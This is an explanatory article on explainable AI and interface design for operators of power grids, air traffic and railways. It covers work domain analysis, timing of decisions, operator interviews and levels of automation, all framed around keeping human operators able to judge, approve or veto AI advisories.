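# Explainable AI and operator interfaces in safety-critical infrastructure control

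## Operators, AI agents and the control rooms they share

Explainable AI for infrastructure control is a field of research and engineering that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who run power grids, air traffic and railways. An operator is the person responsible for the controlled system, such as a grid dispatcher, an air traffic controller or a railway traffic manager. In this field, an agent is an AI system that recommends control actions in the operator's work environment or carries them out itself. An advisory is a single action that the agent proposes, such as "turn this aircraft 20 degrees left" or "open that breaker at the substation".

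Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, worked with two grid companies, two railways and Portugal's air navigation provider to compare how operators make decisions in the three kinds of control room. Although the physics differs a good deal, operators in all three face far more possible actions than anyone can check, forecasts that may be wrong, conflicting goals and a deadline.

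### The grid dispatcher

Dispatchers watch the transmission network day and night and keep it within its limits on heat, voltage and frequency. Much of the work concerns line loading, the current in a line as a share of the most it can carry without overheating. An overloaded line heats up, expands and sags, and protection equipment eventually disconnects it. Its power then shifts at once onto neighbouring lines, which may overload too, and this can start a blackout.

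Under the N-1 rule, a power network must be within its limits now and stay within them after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a generator. Suppose two identical parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and are each carrying 60. If one trips, the other has to carry 120 megawatts, which is 20 over its limit. The dispatcher must therefore act while both lines are still working, either by reducing the total flow to 100 megawatts or by having a remedy ready that works fast enough after the fault.

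One remedy is redispatch, in which the dispatcher orders one power station to produce less and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, to produce more. This costs money. Dispatchers can also limit consumption or draw on batteries. A cheaper option is a topology action, which changes how lines are connected at a substation to redirect power flows. In the simplest case, the substation has two busbars, which work as junctions, and every line, generator or load there connects to one or the other. Moving a line between busbars opens and closes routes for the current and can have effects far away. A substation with N elements allows up to 2^N arrangements, or up to 64 for six elements and 1,024 for ten (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025, *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*).

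The time a dispatcher has to decide depends on the remedy. Mussi and colleagues describe a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line can tolerate an overload for 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, the dispatcher has 8 minutes to decide on redispatch. A switching action that takes 2 minutes would leave 18. Engineers today mostly use this time to search for a remedy by hand. They think of one from experience, run it in a simulator, and try another if it fails.

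### The en-route air traffic controller

An en-route controller looks after aircraft between their departure and arrival areas, within a block of airspace called a sector. The controller's radar display shows each aircraft's position, altitude and speed, and its flight plan shows where it is due to go. In most radar-controlled en-route airspace, the controller must keep any two aircraft either at least 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) apart vertically. A conflict is a predicted loss of this separation, which the controller can still prevent.

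Controllers prevent a loss of separation mainly by changing an aircraft's heading (which they call vectoring), altitude or speed. Two airliners flying head-on at the same altitude, each at 450 knots, close at 15 nautical miles a minute. If they are 80 nautical miles apart, they lose separation in five minutes. In that time, the controller has to notice the conflict, choose a solution that creates no new one, radio the instruction, hear the pilot read it back and leave the aircraft room to turn.

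Other people in air traffic management have more time to make decisions. Supervisors often decide an hour or two ahead when to split a busy sector in two or merge quiet ones, though they may have to decide within minutes if a controller falls ill. Traffic flow managers adjust routes and departure times hours or days in advance.

### The railway traffic manager

Delays, broken equipment and short-notice maintenance regularly disrupt a railway's dense timetable. The traffic manager monitors trains across a region and reschedules them by changing their speed, path or platform, and so the order in which they use a stretch of track. On most main lines, signalling equipment prevents two trains from entering the same section, so a poor decision by the traffic manager is more likely to delay trains than to endanger them.

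The job is hard because delays spread. Holding a freight train to let an express pass may look right at one junction but block a third train 40 minutes later in another operator's region. Mussi and colleagues put the timescale for emergency decisions at minutes and for ordinary adjustments at minutes to a few hours. Many of these decisions need agreement with train companies and maintenance crews, who have their own priorities.

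### What AI agents do in these rooms today

AI has gone furthest in tasks that give operators more time to decide. On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of SMART, a traffic planning system, around Washington, D.C. According to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026), the system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to find congestion before it forms. It does not control aircraft, and FAA staff must review its recommendations. SMART coordinates schedules and trajectories while aircraft are still on the ground, according to the agency's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (FAA, 2026). The aviation magazine FLYING reported a plan to start with en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above and to leave the separation of aircraft to human controllers. SMART therefore advises flow managers,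 who have hours to act, rather than controllers, who have five minutes. AI advisories for resolving conflicts in flight are still mostly prototypes tested with controllers.

Grid companies are about as cautious. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage network. GridOptions presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the operator. In the United States, the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). PJM, a large American grid operator, already uses an AI tool for the office work of reviewing applications from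 new power plants. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, sees a major role for AI but rules out autonomous operation of the grid and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever".

Swiss Federal Railways runs a Rail Control System that monitors traffic in real time and offers routing options, and Deutsche Bahn has an automatic dispatching assistant. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that conventional systems of this kind rely on operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and optimisation. Agents that learn to reschedule trains are still at the research stage and run in simulators such as Flatland.

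Operators seem to want automation but distrust it a little. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators considered automation essential for a grid with more volatile generation, but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills it would demand. Past experience with too many tools and outdated systems contributed to their hesitation. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but a design team can check whether its own control room has the same problems with tools.

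### How a learning agent arrives at an action

Many of the agents now in trials learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator. At each step the agent receives an observation s of the system (for a grid, the line flows and breaker positions), takes an action a and receives a reward r, a number by which the designers express success. A designer might, for instance, award one point for every time step without a blackout. In a common variant, Q-learning, the agent gradually builds an estimate of the total reward that will follow from each action:

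Q(s, a) ≈ expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q. The resulting rule, which assigns an action to every observation, is its policy.

Nobody can read that policy directly, because it exists only as the numerical weights of neural networks. Fabrizio and colleagues trained agents on a small simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, with a decision every five minutes. One network encodes the state of the grid around each line, a manager agent picks which line needs attention, and that line's own agent chooses the topology action. The system has 22 trained networks, plus 22 frozen copies used only for training. In simulation, one version kept the grid running for an average of 5,667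 steps on the validation scenarios, or nearly 20 days, compared with 998 steps for doing nothing. But a dispatcher inspecting the system would find only that one switching action scored slightly higher than another. Because the score combines days of expected consequences into one number, it does not show which overload determined the choice.

Mussi and colleagues argue that splitting a large decision among several agents makes each part simpler and so easier to understand. This is partly true. In the grid experiment, each low-level agent deals with only one line, so the dispatcher knows where to look, but the choice for that line still comes from a neural network. Fabrizio and colleagues value reinforcement learning because it can find cheap remedies that dispatchers don't know or aren't used to. Experienced operators will have the most trouble recognising these advisories as sound, even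 though they are the most useful ones.

### Transparency, explanation and trust

The word "transparency" has two meanings in this field. Domain transparency means showing the operator the physical and procedural limits that any action must stay within, whether a person or an AI takes it. For example, a diagram can show the headings that would keep an aircraft clear of all others, which would be useful even without an AI. Cognitive engineers use a model of the work, called the abstraction hierarchy, to decide which limits to show. Agent transparency means showing the operator the AI agent's current actions, goals and level of confidence.

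An explanation is information that answers an operator's question about why the agent proposes or does something. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), a study of air traffic controllers, similarly distinguishes transparency, which covers what a system does and how it works, from explainability, which covers why it did one thing and not another. A system can have either without the other. A company could publish every detail of a neural network without helping controllers understand its decisions, while a message that two flight paths converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes explains an alert without revealing anything about the algorithm. The message is a fact about the traffic, which suggests that much of an explanation can come from the domain itself.

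Situation awareness is the operator's perception and understanding of the current state and of what will happen next. A mental model is a longer-lasting working idea of how something behaves, which lets the operator predict it. Operators need a mental model of the network and another of the agent, including the situations in which the agent performs badly. Pham, Ali and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that when operators have only seconds to decide, live transparency helps with the decision at hand, while explanations mainly improve the operator's mental model for next time. When there is enough time for review, both can inform the decision.

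Overtrust means relying on an agent more than its reliability justifies, and undertrust means making too little use of a reliable one. Mussi and colleagues describe a dispatcher who, in an emergency, relies on the agent's recommendations, neglects a manual intervention that a congested line needs, and so lets failures cascade. Undertrust is less dramatic, since the operator just solves by hand what the agent has already solved. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the agent's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that reliance is appropriate. If an agent is right 95 times in 100, an operator who accepts everything will also carry out its five mistakes.

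### Explanations for operators and for everyone else

Operators, developers and accident investigators need different explanations of an AI agent. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose guidance Fennedy and colleagues follow, separates operational explainability, for end users, from development explainability, for designers and auditors. A developer can spend a week finding out which inputs drive the agent's errors across thousands of cases. An accident investigator needs a record that allows one decision to be reconstructed months later. An operator needs an immediate answer about one advisory. A chart that ranks the influence of 40 input variables may help the developer but be useless to an operator at a radar screen. EASA's definition of explainability therefore covers the timing and level of detail of information as well as its content, and regulators' requirements for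 a system differ with the audience.

The same person can belong to more than one audience. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers about a hypothetical advisory to vector one aircraft and change another's altitude. All eight said they would want an explanation if they had to write a report on the advisory, and seven if they had to justify the decision to a supervisor. They were less likely to want one if the advisory matched their own view of the traffic. They answered without the pressure of live traffic, but their answers suggest that part of what controllers want from explanations can wait until the aircraft have passed.

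### Judging an advisory in the time available

Pham and colleagues hold that a controller must be able to accept, reject or modify any advisory, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that controllers bear the ultimate responsibility for operational safety. Agents differ in how much authority they have, from those that only recommend actions to those that act unless someone stops them. Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how far human oversight is feasible, even as regulation increasingly demands it.

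The difficulty is mostly a lack of time. In the earlier grid example, the dispatcher had 8 minutes to decide on redispatch. If the agent takes 3 minutes to compute an advisory, the dispatcher has 5 left to judge it. A dispatcher who spends them solving the problem again from scratch gains little from the agent and may not finish, but one who accepts the advisory unchecked is responsible for a decision that the agent in effect made. Designers therefore need to give operators enough information to tell a sound advisory from a bad one without redoing the agent's work, in a form they can absorb within seconds or minutes.

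## Analysing the work and what operators need explained

To choose that information, a design team must first establish what makes an action in the system sound or unsound, whoever takes it. The usual method is cognitive work analysis, which grew out of the work of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Kim Vicente, an engineer in Canada, set it out as a series of steps. *Designing for Situation Awareness*, by Mulder, Borst and van Paassen, lists six. The team analyses the work domain (the system under control and its surroundings), then the control tasks, the strategies available for each task, the division of work among people and machines, and the skills the work demands. Finally, it designs the interface.

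Mulder and colleagues consider the work domain analysis the most important step. The team first studies the airspace or the grid itself, rather than how operators think about it, because weather, breakdowns and other people's decisions affect these systems in ways no designer can list in advance. A display built around expected events stops helping when something else happens, but the physical limits on action still hold.

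### Five levels, from purposes to parts

The result of a work domain analysis is an abstraction hierarchy, a model of the domain in five levels. A domestic heating system makes a simple example:

- Functional purpose is what the system is for: warm rooms at a bearable cost.
- Abstract function covers the laws that govern the system. The rooms stay warm only if as much heat comes in as leaks out.
- Generalised function covers the processes that put those laws to work, here heating water and circulating it.
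- Physical function covers the equipment and what it can do: a 20-kilowatt boiler, a pump, some radiators.
- Physical form covers the place and present state of each part, such as a half-closed valve in the hall.

Means-ends links connect each level to its neighbours. The level above shows why something is there, and the level below shows how it is achieved. The pump runs to circulate hot water (why), and the pump and the open valves make the water circulate (how). Someone in a cold room can follow the links down from the purpose to the half-closed valve.

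Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, stress that the hierarchy contains what anyone would need to know to do the work, but not how to do it or who does it. An operator can therefore check an AI agent's advisory against the hierarchy without knowing how the agent produced the advisory.

### An aircraft conflict, level by level

For conflict resolution, Borst and colleagues adapted a hierarchy that their laboratory at Delft University of Technology had developed for pilots who keep their own distance from other traffic. The main difference is that a controller looks after many aircraft.

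The functional purpose is flight that is safe, productive and efficient. Mulder and colleagues say that safety was obvious from the start. They added productivity and efficiency after simulations in which some safe manoeuvres sent an aircraft back the way it had come or took a very long time to resolve the conflict.

The abstract function level covers the motion of aircraft relative to one another and the resulting separation. The Delft group had the most difficulty with this level because the physics of flight describes how one aircraft moves but not how two stay apart. The group ran numerous simulations to find a usable description.

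A calculation shows what the level contains. Take the two airliners from the earlier example, flying head-on at 450 knots and d nautical miles apart. If the controller turns one of them by an angle φ, its path relative to the other swings by half that angle, because the speeds are equal. The two then pass at a distance of

d × sin(φ/2)

If two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same speed, one can stay at least 5 nautical miles from the other by turning about 7 degrees when they are 80 miles apart, 14 degrees at 40 miles or 29 degrees at 20 miles (ignoring wind and the time the turn takes). An ordinary radar display shows the aircraft's positions but not these angles.

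Generalised function covers the manoeuvres (changes of heading and speed) and their coordination so that resolving one conflict does not create another. Physical function covers the aircraft, with their minimum and maximum speeds, and the equipment for directing them. Physical form is each aircraft's location and current state.

Mulder and colleagues use the hierarchy to explain what is wrong with many automated aids. Designers usually show the bottom levels (positions, controls) and the top one (an alert that safety is at risk) but leave the two middle levels hidden in the software. Pilots who tried such aids for keeping their own separation from other aircraft were left with questions like "Why does the automation propose this solution?" and "What if I don't?" The answers to both are at the level of relative motion, which the aids did not display.

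### A congested line, level by level

The following grid example is invented. Power stations supply a city over the two parallel lines from the earlier N-1 example. Each line can carry 100 megawatts and is carrying 60. A third, longer route can carry 40 megawatts but carries nothing because one of its breakers is open. The route has three times the impedance, or opposition to current, of either main line. An agent proposes closing the breaker.

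The functional purpose is to keep the city supplied at a reasonable cost without damaging equipment. Abstract function includes the balance of generation and consumption, the heating of lines by current, and the rule that power divides among parallel routes in inverse proportion to their impedance. It also includes the N-1 rule, the standard dispatchers use to judge whether the margins are good enough. Generalised function covers generating, transmitting, consuming and rerouting power. Physical function covers the lines with their ratings, the breakers, and the power stations with the time each needs to change its output. Physical form is the present state of this equipment, including which breakers are open, how warm the lines are and what is out for maintenance.

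A dispatcher can now use the links to judge the advisory. Closing the breaker gives the current another route. This matters because, with the breaker open, losing one main line puts all 120 megawatts on the other, which breaks the N-1 rule. With it closed, the surviving main line takes 90 megawatts and the long route 30, both within their ratings. The dispatcher can also see when the same advisory would be bad. If the long route could carry only 25 megawatts, it would overload after the fault, and protection equipment might disconnect it, putting all 120 megawatts back on the surviving main line.

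### From the links to a list of contents

The operator may need any fact used in following a link. Going through the two examples gives a first list of what each display has to contain.

| Level | Air traffic controller | Grid dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Predicted separation, added distance and delay | Supply at risk, cost of each remedy |
| Abstract function | Headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft too close to another | Flow in each line now and after the loss of any other element |
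| Generalised function | Available manoeuvres and any new conflicts they create | Available remedies and their effect on the flows |
| Physical function | Each aircraft's speed limits | Line ratings, time each power station or breaker needs |
| Physical form | Position, altitude, heading, speed, next waypoint | Breaker positions, line temperatures, outages |

Operators need to see how items of information are linked, as well as the items themselves. A dispatcher who sees a breaker on one screen and a post-fault flow on another still has to work out that the breaker changes the flow. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the mental burden on users who have to link data from several screens and applications by hand before they can decide. Displaying the items so that these links are visible is a separate design problem.

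The list also has to match what the sensors can supply. In the aircraft case, Borst and colleagues found that it did not. Radar provides position, ground speed, altitude and call sign, but not an aircraft's speed limits or its next waypoint. Aircraft can broadcast the missing data over a digital link called ADS-B, but field studies have reported position offsets of up to 7.5 nautical miles, more than the 5-mile separation minimum. Such an error enters at the level of physical form and travels up the links, where it can make a heading that leads to a loss of separation look safe. On the grid, one wrongly reported breaker position can falsify every flow computed from it. It would make sense to record a source and a likely error beside each item on the list.

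### Putting the work on a timeline

An abstraction hierarchy can show that a dispatcher needs to know the flow after the worst fault, but not whether this is urgent now or in ten minutes, because it does not represent time. The Joint Control Framework adds timing. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and … control systems*, start by mapping the ongoing processes and who controls each one. They then mark three kinds of event on a timeline: perception points (where someone takes in information), decision points and action points. A person or a machine can be responsible for any of them.

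The timeline, called a score, has six parallel lines, like a musical stave. The lower five correspond roughly to the levels of the abstraction hierarchy, from physical objects at level 1 to overarching goals at level 5. Level 6, framing, is for recognising the kind of situation at hand.

One of their examples is a landing clearance in a simulated control tower. The controller reads the aircraft's position and call sign on the radar (a perception at level 1) and recognises that it is ready to land (a decision at level 6). The controller then checks the wind, decides that it suits the landing plan (level 3) and reports it to the pilot. After scanning the runway in several glances, the controller judges it clear (level 2), decides that the aircraft may land (level 6) and gives the clearance. All the perceptions are at level 1 but the decisions reach level 6, and the controller has to rely on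 experience to get from one to the other.

In their second example, a design concept for managing drones over a city, the display shows information at the same level as the operator's decision. The operator sees congestion as a heat map (level 4), decides whether it is acceptable, and sets a limit. This is easy as long as the operator trusts the map, but an operator who doubts it has to go down to the level of individual drones to find out what produced the colour.

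For a team designing explanations, a gap on the score between the level of the information and the level of the decision shows where the operator has to infer something. Suppose that in the invented grid example one main line trips while the breaker is still open, and the dispatcher again has 18 minutes to decide on a switching action. At minute 3 the agent proposes "close the breaker", which is information at level 1. The dispatcher has to decide whether the new flows leave enough margin, which is a decision at level 4. The figures of 90 and 30 megawatts therefore have to arrive with the advisory. The maintenance history of the long route can wait until someone asks for it.

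Mussi and colleagues recommend combining the Joint Control Framework with ecological interface design, the method that puts the limits from the hierarchy on the display. Designers would use ecological interface design to decide what to show and how, and the Joint Control Framework to decide when to show it and for which activity. The recommendation rests on reasoning, and Mussi and colleagues say that no generic "cookbook" for human-automation interaction exists yet. As of 2020, Lundberg and Johansson had not taken their framework through a complete design cycle or measured how much effort it takes.

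### Building the timeline with operators

A later study, *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains* (Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues, 2024), offers a practical way to draw up a score. The researchers ran workshops with eight experienced operators from Swedish air traffic control, railway traffic control and vessel traffic service, which advises ships in difficult waters. The operators looked at a sequence of images showing a challenging but not unusual situation. They spent ten minutes alone writing on sticky notes what they would do and decide, and what information they would need. Then they compared notes and arranged them on a shared timeline, with a different colour each for perceptions, decisions, actions and equipment. The researchers refined the result afterwards.

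In all three domains, the sign of trouble was on a screen before the operator noticed it. In the air traffic case, the conflict detection tool had already displayed the conflict, but the controller found it later during an ordinary scan and used the tool only to confirm it. The railway controller learned of a signal wrongly left at red when the driver of the stopped train phoned. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the problem to the shift from watching all the traffic to working on one part of it, and doubt that more alarms alone would help. A design team should therefore ask what the operator is likely to be busy with when an advisory appears, because even a correct and well-drawn explanation is of little use if the operator is looking at another pair of aircraft.

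The study covers one scenario per domain, and the operators reconstructed the events from experience, so its order of events is more reliable than its timing. That is usually enough for a first design. A team that needs to know whether an explanation takes four or fourteen seconds to read has to measure it in a simulator.

### Finding out which questions operators ask

The hierarchy and the timeline show what an operator could need to know, but operators may not want it explained, or may want something else. Fennedy and colleagues asked them directly, because earlier prototypes for explaining advice to air traffic controllers were mostly based on researchers' intuitions about good explanations and often did no better than unexplained advice.

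The study's eight controllers, two women and six men from four countries, had 7.8 years of experience on average, and three were also instructors. Each took part in a video session of two to three and a half hours with a shared virtual whiteboard. The session began with an interview about AI and about the explanations they had received or given in training. They then imagined receiving the two-aircraft advisory described earlier while managing a busy sector at peak time. The researchers went through eleven goals that a controller might have at that moment, in a different random order for each person. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice, whether an explanation was necessary and, if so, what it should contain. Finally, the controllers sorted the goals, in most cases by importance.

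The goals came from a general framework for explainable AI whose original examples included house prices and diabetes risk. Fennedy and colleagues rewrote all eleven for air traffic control. The answers for nine of them follow.

| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report on the action and its rationale | All 8 |
| Telling a supervisor why this is the safest option | 7 |
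| Getting different advice for two similar conflicts | 6 |
| Learning new solutions from the AI | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Modifying the advice slightly | 4 |
| Weighing the effect on a neighbouring sector | 4 |
| Doubting the advice because the system is new | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | None, though 1 wanted the option |

The other two goals were to check that the advice was safe and to investigate a possible bias, such as a habit of dealing with the higher aircraft first. The controllers expressed a strong need for explanations for these goals too.

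Almost everyone wanted explanations for reports and for conversations with supervisors, but these uses ranked last in importance, with median places of 9.25 and 9.5 out of 11. Several controllers regarded them as paperwork with no effect on live traffic. Safety ranked first, with a median of 1.5. A team that chose what to build by votes alone would therefore favour reporting over uses that controllers considered more important.

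The answers about doubt suggest that explanations may not win over sceptics. Five of the eight controllers thought an explanation unnecessary when they distrusted the system, and one said that distrust would make them sceptical of the explanation as well. When they disagreed with the advice, some had no use for the reasons behind it because they had already rejected it, while another said that an explanation could completely change the decision. Since most would reject advice they disagreed with, an explanation could help most in these cases, and a button that shows it on request would suit both groups.

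The controllers asked for modest things during live work: a "Why?" button, highlighting of the relevant traffic on the radar, a preview of what happens if they accept, and a few keywords instead of sentences. One preferred text or pictures to audio, which can be misheard. The controllers wanted more detail afterwards, for example in a replay of the radar picture. They remembered a similar division in their training, where instructors explain fast-moving traffic by talking and pointing at the screen, and leave longer discussion for a pause or a debriefing.

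Sorting such questions by the hierarchy shows which kind of answer each needs. Whether an advisory keeps two aircraft far enough apart is a question about relative motion, so domain transparency can answer it. The traffic may also explain why the system treated two similar conflicts differently, for example if one aircraft was 30 knots faster. If the traffic shows no such difference, the explanation has to come from the agent.

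### What eight interviews can support

Eight interviews are usually enough to find common questions, but rare, serious worries can be missed. If one controller in four would raise a certain question unprompted, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight randomly chosen controllers will raise it. For a question that one in twenty would raise, the chance is only about a third.

A sample of eight controllers is a poor measure of how common a need is. Even if the eight had been chosen at random, a need found in six of them could be shared by anywhere from about 35% to 97% of all controllers, and the difference between six and seven is not meaningful. Fennedy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the ranking of the eleven goals (p = 0.098), but a sample this small would detect only large differences. They recruited the controllers online, and only three of the eight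 held a rating for area control, the work en-route controllers do.

The controllers were also predicting their own behaviour with an imaginary system, a limitation that a larger sample would not remove. People who say they want the reasons for a decision may ignore them in heavy traffic. Others say they don't need reasons when they agree with the system, but they may be agreeing with a mistake. This second case deserves designers' attention, because if the operator and the system share a wrong assumption, no disagreement will prompt an explanation. The interviews can suggest which questions an explanation should answer, but an experiment is needed to show whether answering them improves decisions.

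### Common errors

The most tempting mistake is to model the existing procedure instead of the domain, because procedures are already written down and operators describe their work in terms of them. But a procedure records only one accepted way to solve the problem, often chosen to suit the tools of the time. For example, if a grid team's model contains the instruction "if the corridor is overloaded, order redispatch", the display built from it will show power stations and their costs. When the agent proposes closing a breaker on the long route, the display will not help the dispatcher judge that remedy, although it may be cheaper than redispatch and just as safe. Analysts can check each item in the hierarchy by asking whether it would still be true if a machine did the work, or if the company rewrote its manual.

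A team can also mistake the agent's inputs for the whole domain. Mulder and colleagues note that cockpit automation may take account of traffic but not terrain. If the hierarchy contains only the variables that the agent processes, the display will omit whatever the agent ignores, and the operator will lose the chance to catch the errors that the agent cannot.

Rushing the analysis also causes problems. The Delft group spent several years on the separation problem and revised its hierarchy repeatedly as prototypes and tests exposed gaps. Few companies can spend years on this, but a first version that nobody has tried on a difficult past incident is probably missing a purpose or a limit. Engineers who know the physics and operators who know the exceptions both need to take part in that test, since each group tends to leave out what the other finds obvious.

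The equivalent error in interviews is to ask operators whether they would like explanations, because most people will say yes. Fennedy and colleagues got more useful answers by keeping the traffic and the advice the same and changing only the controller's goal. That change reduced the number who wanted explanations from eight out of eight to almost none.

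## Deciding who acts and when the operator can intervene

The controllers whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed were judging an advisory they could refuse. If the agent had been about to turn the aircraft without their approval, they would have needed to know first that a turn was coming and how to stop it, and then the reason for it. A team should therefore decide how much authority the agent has before designing any explanations.

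### Levels of automation

Most discussions of authority use the vocabulary of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. For choosing and acting, they use a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan's work in the 1970s:

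1. The operator gets no help.
2. The agent lists every possible action.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It proposes one.
5. It carries out its proposal if the operator approves.
6. It gives the operator a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the operator afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the operator only on request.
9. It acts and determines for itself whether to inform the operator.
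10. It acts alone and ignores the operator.

A single number for the level of automation can be misleading because the level can differ between the four stages. The decision-support tool GridOptions is at about level 3 for choosing an action because it offers the dispatcher several options, but software does most of the analysis. A dispatcher who sees only the flows the agent has computed has full authority over the decision but no independent way to check it.

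Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. Moving from level 4 to level 6, for example, means a dispatcher no longer has to give orders but must watch for orders that should be stopped.

### Consent and exception

If the operator does nothing, the agent waits at level 5 (management by consent) but acts at level 6 (management by exception). Consent is safer where a wrong action would do more harm than a late one, while exception is safer where delay is the bigger danger and the operator may be busy.

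The choice also determines what an explanation is for:

| Agent's authority | If the operator does nothing | What the explanation has to help with |
|---|---|---|
| Informs only | Nothing changes | Noticing and understanding the problem |
| Acts with consent | Nothing changes | Finding out whether the proposal is good enough to approve |
| Acts unless vetoed | The agent acts | Finding a reason to stop the action, if there is one |
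| Acts, then informs | The action stands | Seeing what changed and whether it can be undone |

### The last time to decide

The operator has to receive and read an explanation before what Mussi and colleagues call the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the action's lead time (the time it needs to take effect). Suppose that at 14:00 an agent forecasts that protection equipment will trip an overloaded line at 14:20. Redispatch needs 15 minutes and switching needs 2, so the decision on redispatch is due by 14:05 and the decision on switching by 14:18.

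If the dispatcher notices the advisory at 14:01 and needs a minute to give an order, three minutes are left to read about and assess redispatch, and 16 minutes to do the same for switching. An explanation that takes four minutes to read would suit the switching decision but take too long for redispatch.

The dispatcher can't decide on redispatch and switching separately, because after 14:05 switching is the only remedy left. If a simulation at 14:10 shows that switching would overload another line, it is too late to redispatch. The dispatcher therefore needs to know before 14:05 whether switching will work, and an explanation of the redispatch proposal should include this. Mussi and colleagues note that operators must know which actions are available, including any cooldown time before equipment can switch again.

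The deadline and the lead time are both estimates. If the line might trip as early as 14:17 and the power station might take 17 minutes to respond, the last safe moment to order redispatch is 14:00, which is when the advisory appears. A countdown to 14:05 would lead the dispatcher to believe there were five minutes to decide when there might be none, so it makes sense to calculate the countdown from the earliest plausible deadline and the longest plausible lead time.

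Under management by exception, the same calculation limits how long the operator has to veto an action. If redispatch has to start at 14:05, an agent that announces it at 14:00 can give the operator five minutes to object. If the agent needs until 14:04 to find the remedy, it can give the operator only one minute.

### The dilemma of stepping in

In management by exception, the operator waits until something goes wrong and then steps in. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, found that this job is harder than it looks when they tried out a plan of the time called free flight. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would handle only the exceptions. The controllers would be supervising pilots, not AI agents, but they too would have to decide when to take back authority they had handed over.

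Four working controllers, with almost 14 years of experience on average, joined a pilot and a flight dispatcher in a laboratory. They studied the proposed rules, then gathered around a static picture of a future radar display. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft's transponder signalled a radio failure. Its altitude reporting had also failed, just after the crew reported starting a climb. Nobody could tell how high it was, or whether it would land nearby or continue to its home base.

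One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming traffic at once, which another said would be "a mad scramble". They considered asking every crew to announce its manoeuvres in advance, but expected more messages than they could handle. Controlling only the leading aircraft would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace, which might make things worse. They could tell the other crews little in a warning, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. After discussing these options, the controllers decided not to intervene.

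Dekker and Woods describe the decision of when to intervene as a double bind for air traffic controllers. Controllers who step in early have little evidence to justify it and have to restrict many aircraft, because they cannot yet tell which ones matter. Waiting for evidence means taking detailed control of a few aircraft in a situation that is already getting worse. Experience may not help much, because after a successful early intervention, controllers cannot tell whether it was necessary.

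In their view, an alarm doesn't solve the problem because it leaves the decision about when to step in to a fixed threshold, which is usually too early or too late, and makes the operator choose between full automation and full manual control. They would rather the automation continuously show how hard it is working to keep the system within limits. For example, a grid agent could show that it had six workable remedies ten minutes ago and has two now.

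The suggestion follows from Dekker and Woods's distinction between an anomaly, which is a disturbance in the traffic, and an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the disturbance isn't coping. Domain transparency can reveal an overloaded line, but the operator also needs agent transparency to see whether the agent is bringing the overload under control.

The experiment was exploratory, and the controllers worked as a group with no time limit, so the results can't show how often a lone controller in live traffic would get stuck. Still, the controllers reached no agreement, even though conditions were easier than in a real control room. Dekker and Woods report the same pattern in other simulated incidents, which included thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

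### An assistant with three degrees of authority

One way to make the dilemma less dangerous is to hand over only tasks that can go wrong without endangering anyone. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, took this approach with CODA, a prototype assistant for en-route controllers. It has three modes:

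- In Manual, the assistant monitors the traffic and informs the controller, who keeps every task.
- In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for the controller to confirm. This is management by consent.
- In Proactive-Strong, it starts taking over a task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto. This is management by exception.

Veyrié and colleagues chose three levels because more would be hard to keep track of, while an on/off switch would not separate a recommendation from an action.

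A task can be delegated to the assistant only if it involves no clearance that affects separation or safety and has no immediate effect on the distance between aircraft. Its consequences must be limited, and the controller must be able to see, interrupt and reverse it. Neither the traffic nor coordination with other sectors may make the handover ambiguous. Changing an aircraft's transponder code would normally qualify. A speed change may qualify if it smooths the flow of traffic, but not if it keeps two aircraft apart. Any aircraft in a suspected conflict stays with the controller. Delegating a task reassigns it only on the task display and gives the assistant no authority to issue separation clearances.

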